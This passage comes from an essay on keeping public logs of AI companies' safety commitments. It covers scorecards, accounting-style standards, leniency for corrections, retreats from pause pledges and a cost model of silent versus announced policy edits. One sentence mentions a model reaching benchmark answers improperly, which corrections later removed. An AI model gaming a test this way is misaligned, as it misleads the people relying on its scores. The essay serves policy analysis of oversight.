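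Watchdogs could reduce the incentive to promise less by marking companies down for promises they haven't made. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested a table with a column for each company and a row for each thing it should do. A cell would be black if the company had made no promise, orange if it had made one and green if it had acted. A company that promised nothing would have the worst column. The person who had raised the objection called this progress but said nearly all existing commitments were too vague for the table to mean much.

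Gallagher suggests setting AI standards in a similar way to US accounting standards, which come from an independent board overseen by a federal regulator. This would leave companies less choice, because they could not respond to a permanent record by cutting their promises below the required minimum. However, the standards might lag behind the technology, and no developer would have to promise more than the minimum.

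Developers would also be more willing to join if customers and regulators agreed not to penalise corrections that are made promptly and explained, like the one Heron Labs made to its refusal rate. Stark and colleagues explain that Chrome already responds less harshly to an operational mistake in a log than to a serious security failure.

Some companies might abuse this leniency by launching with a flattering number and correcting it after the reviews appear. A monitor could check whether a company's mistakes consistently favored it. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt the company, the chance that eight in a row would help it would be (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256. But on some tests, honest mistakes tend to help the company. Anthropic's BrowseComp corrections, for example, removed answers that the model had reached improperly, and such answers can only raise a score. A one-sided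 record would therefore be a reason to question the company before accusing it.

### Changes made openly

The argument for a log also depends on developers facing consequences when people discover a change. Symantec faced them because Google could act on what it found, but the evidence from AI is less encouraging.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause if it could not meet its own safety requirements. It explained that tests had not shown clearly whether its models had crossed the policy's thresholds, that governments had been slow to act, and that perhaps no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not bind itself while competitors were "blazing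 ahead". A log would have added nothing to what the public knew about this decision, but it could have helped people learn about the smaller changes that Anthropic's account left out.

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has an exception for competitors' behaviour. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

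Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that its reviewers share many of its concerns. They still gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, unchanged from the previous edition. This suggests that a company can publicly abandon a central promise and keep its lead over its competitors. The index covers much more than pause pledges, however, so the grade does not mean the reviewers thought the change was harmless.

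A log matters more for changes that benefit a company only while others still believe the old text. If Heron Labs quietly dropped a promise to notify customers of new risks, the hospital might renew its contract expecting to still receive warnings. A company accused of breaking a rule might add an exception to its policy and imply it had always been there. A company could also publish an inflated score and quietly correct it after launch-day readers have seen it. It might leave other edits unannounced because they are too small to justify the criticism an announcement would bring.

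A simple calculation shows how a log could affect these decisions. Let G be what an edit is worth to the company, A the cost of the criticism if it announces the edit, D the cost if somebody discovers a silent edit, and p the chance of discovery. The company can leave the text alone and gain nothing, or choose one of two edits:

> gain from an announced edit = G − A
>
> expected gain from a silent edit = G − p × D

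If A is 4, D is 20, and a log raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected loss from a silent edit rises from 2 to 18.

| Value of the edit (G) | Best choice without a log | Best choice with a log |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Edit silently | Leave the text alone |
| 10 | Edit silently | Announce the edit |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the same log could prevent a minor edit and lead a developer to make a more valuable one publicly. Anthropic's pause commitment was so well known that p would have been close to 1 even without a log. If dropping it was worth more to the company than avoiding the criticism, announcing the change was the best choice with or without a log.

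The result also depends on D. If discovery costs the company no more than an announcement would have, D is also 4, and a silent edit has an expected cost of 3.6 even with the log, so the company would still do slightly better by saying nothing. The concealment itself has to carry a penalty, on top of any criticism of the change. The hospital could add a contract clause allowing it to leave without paying a fee if Heron Labs changed a safety promise without telling it.
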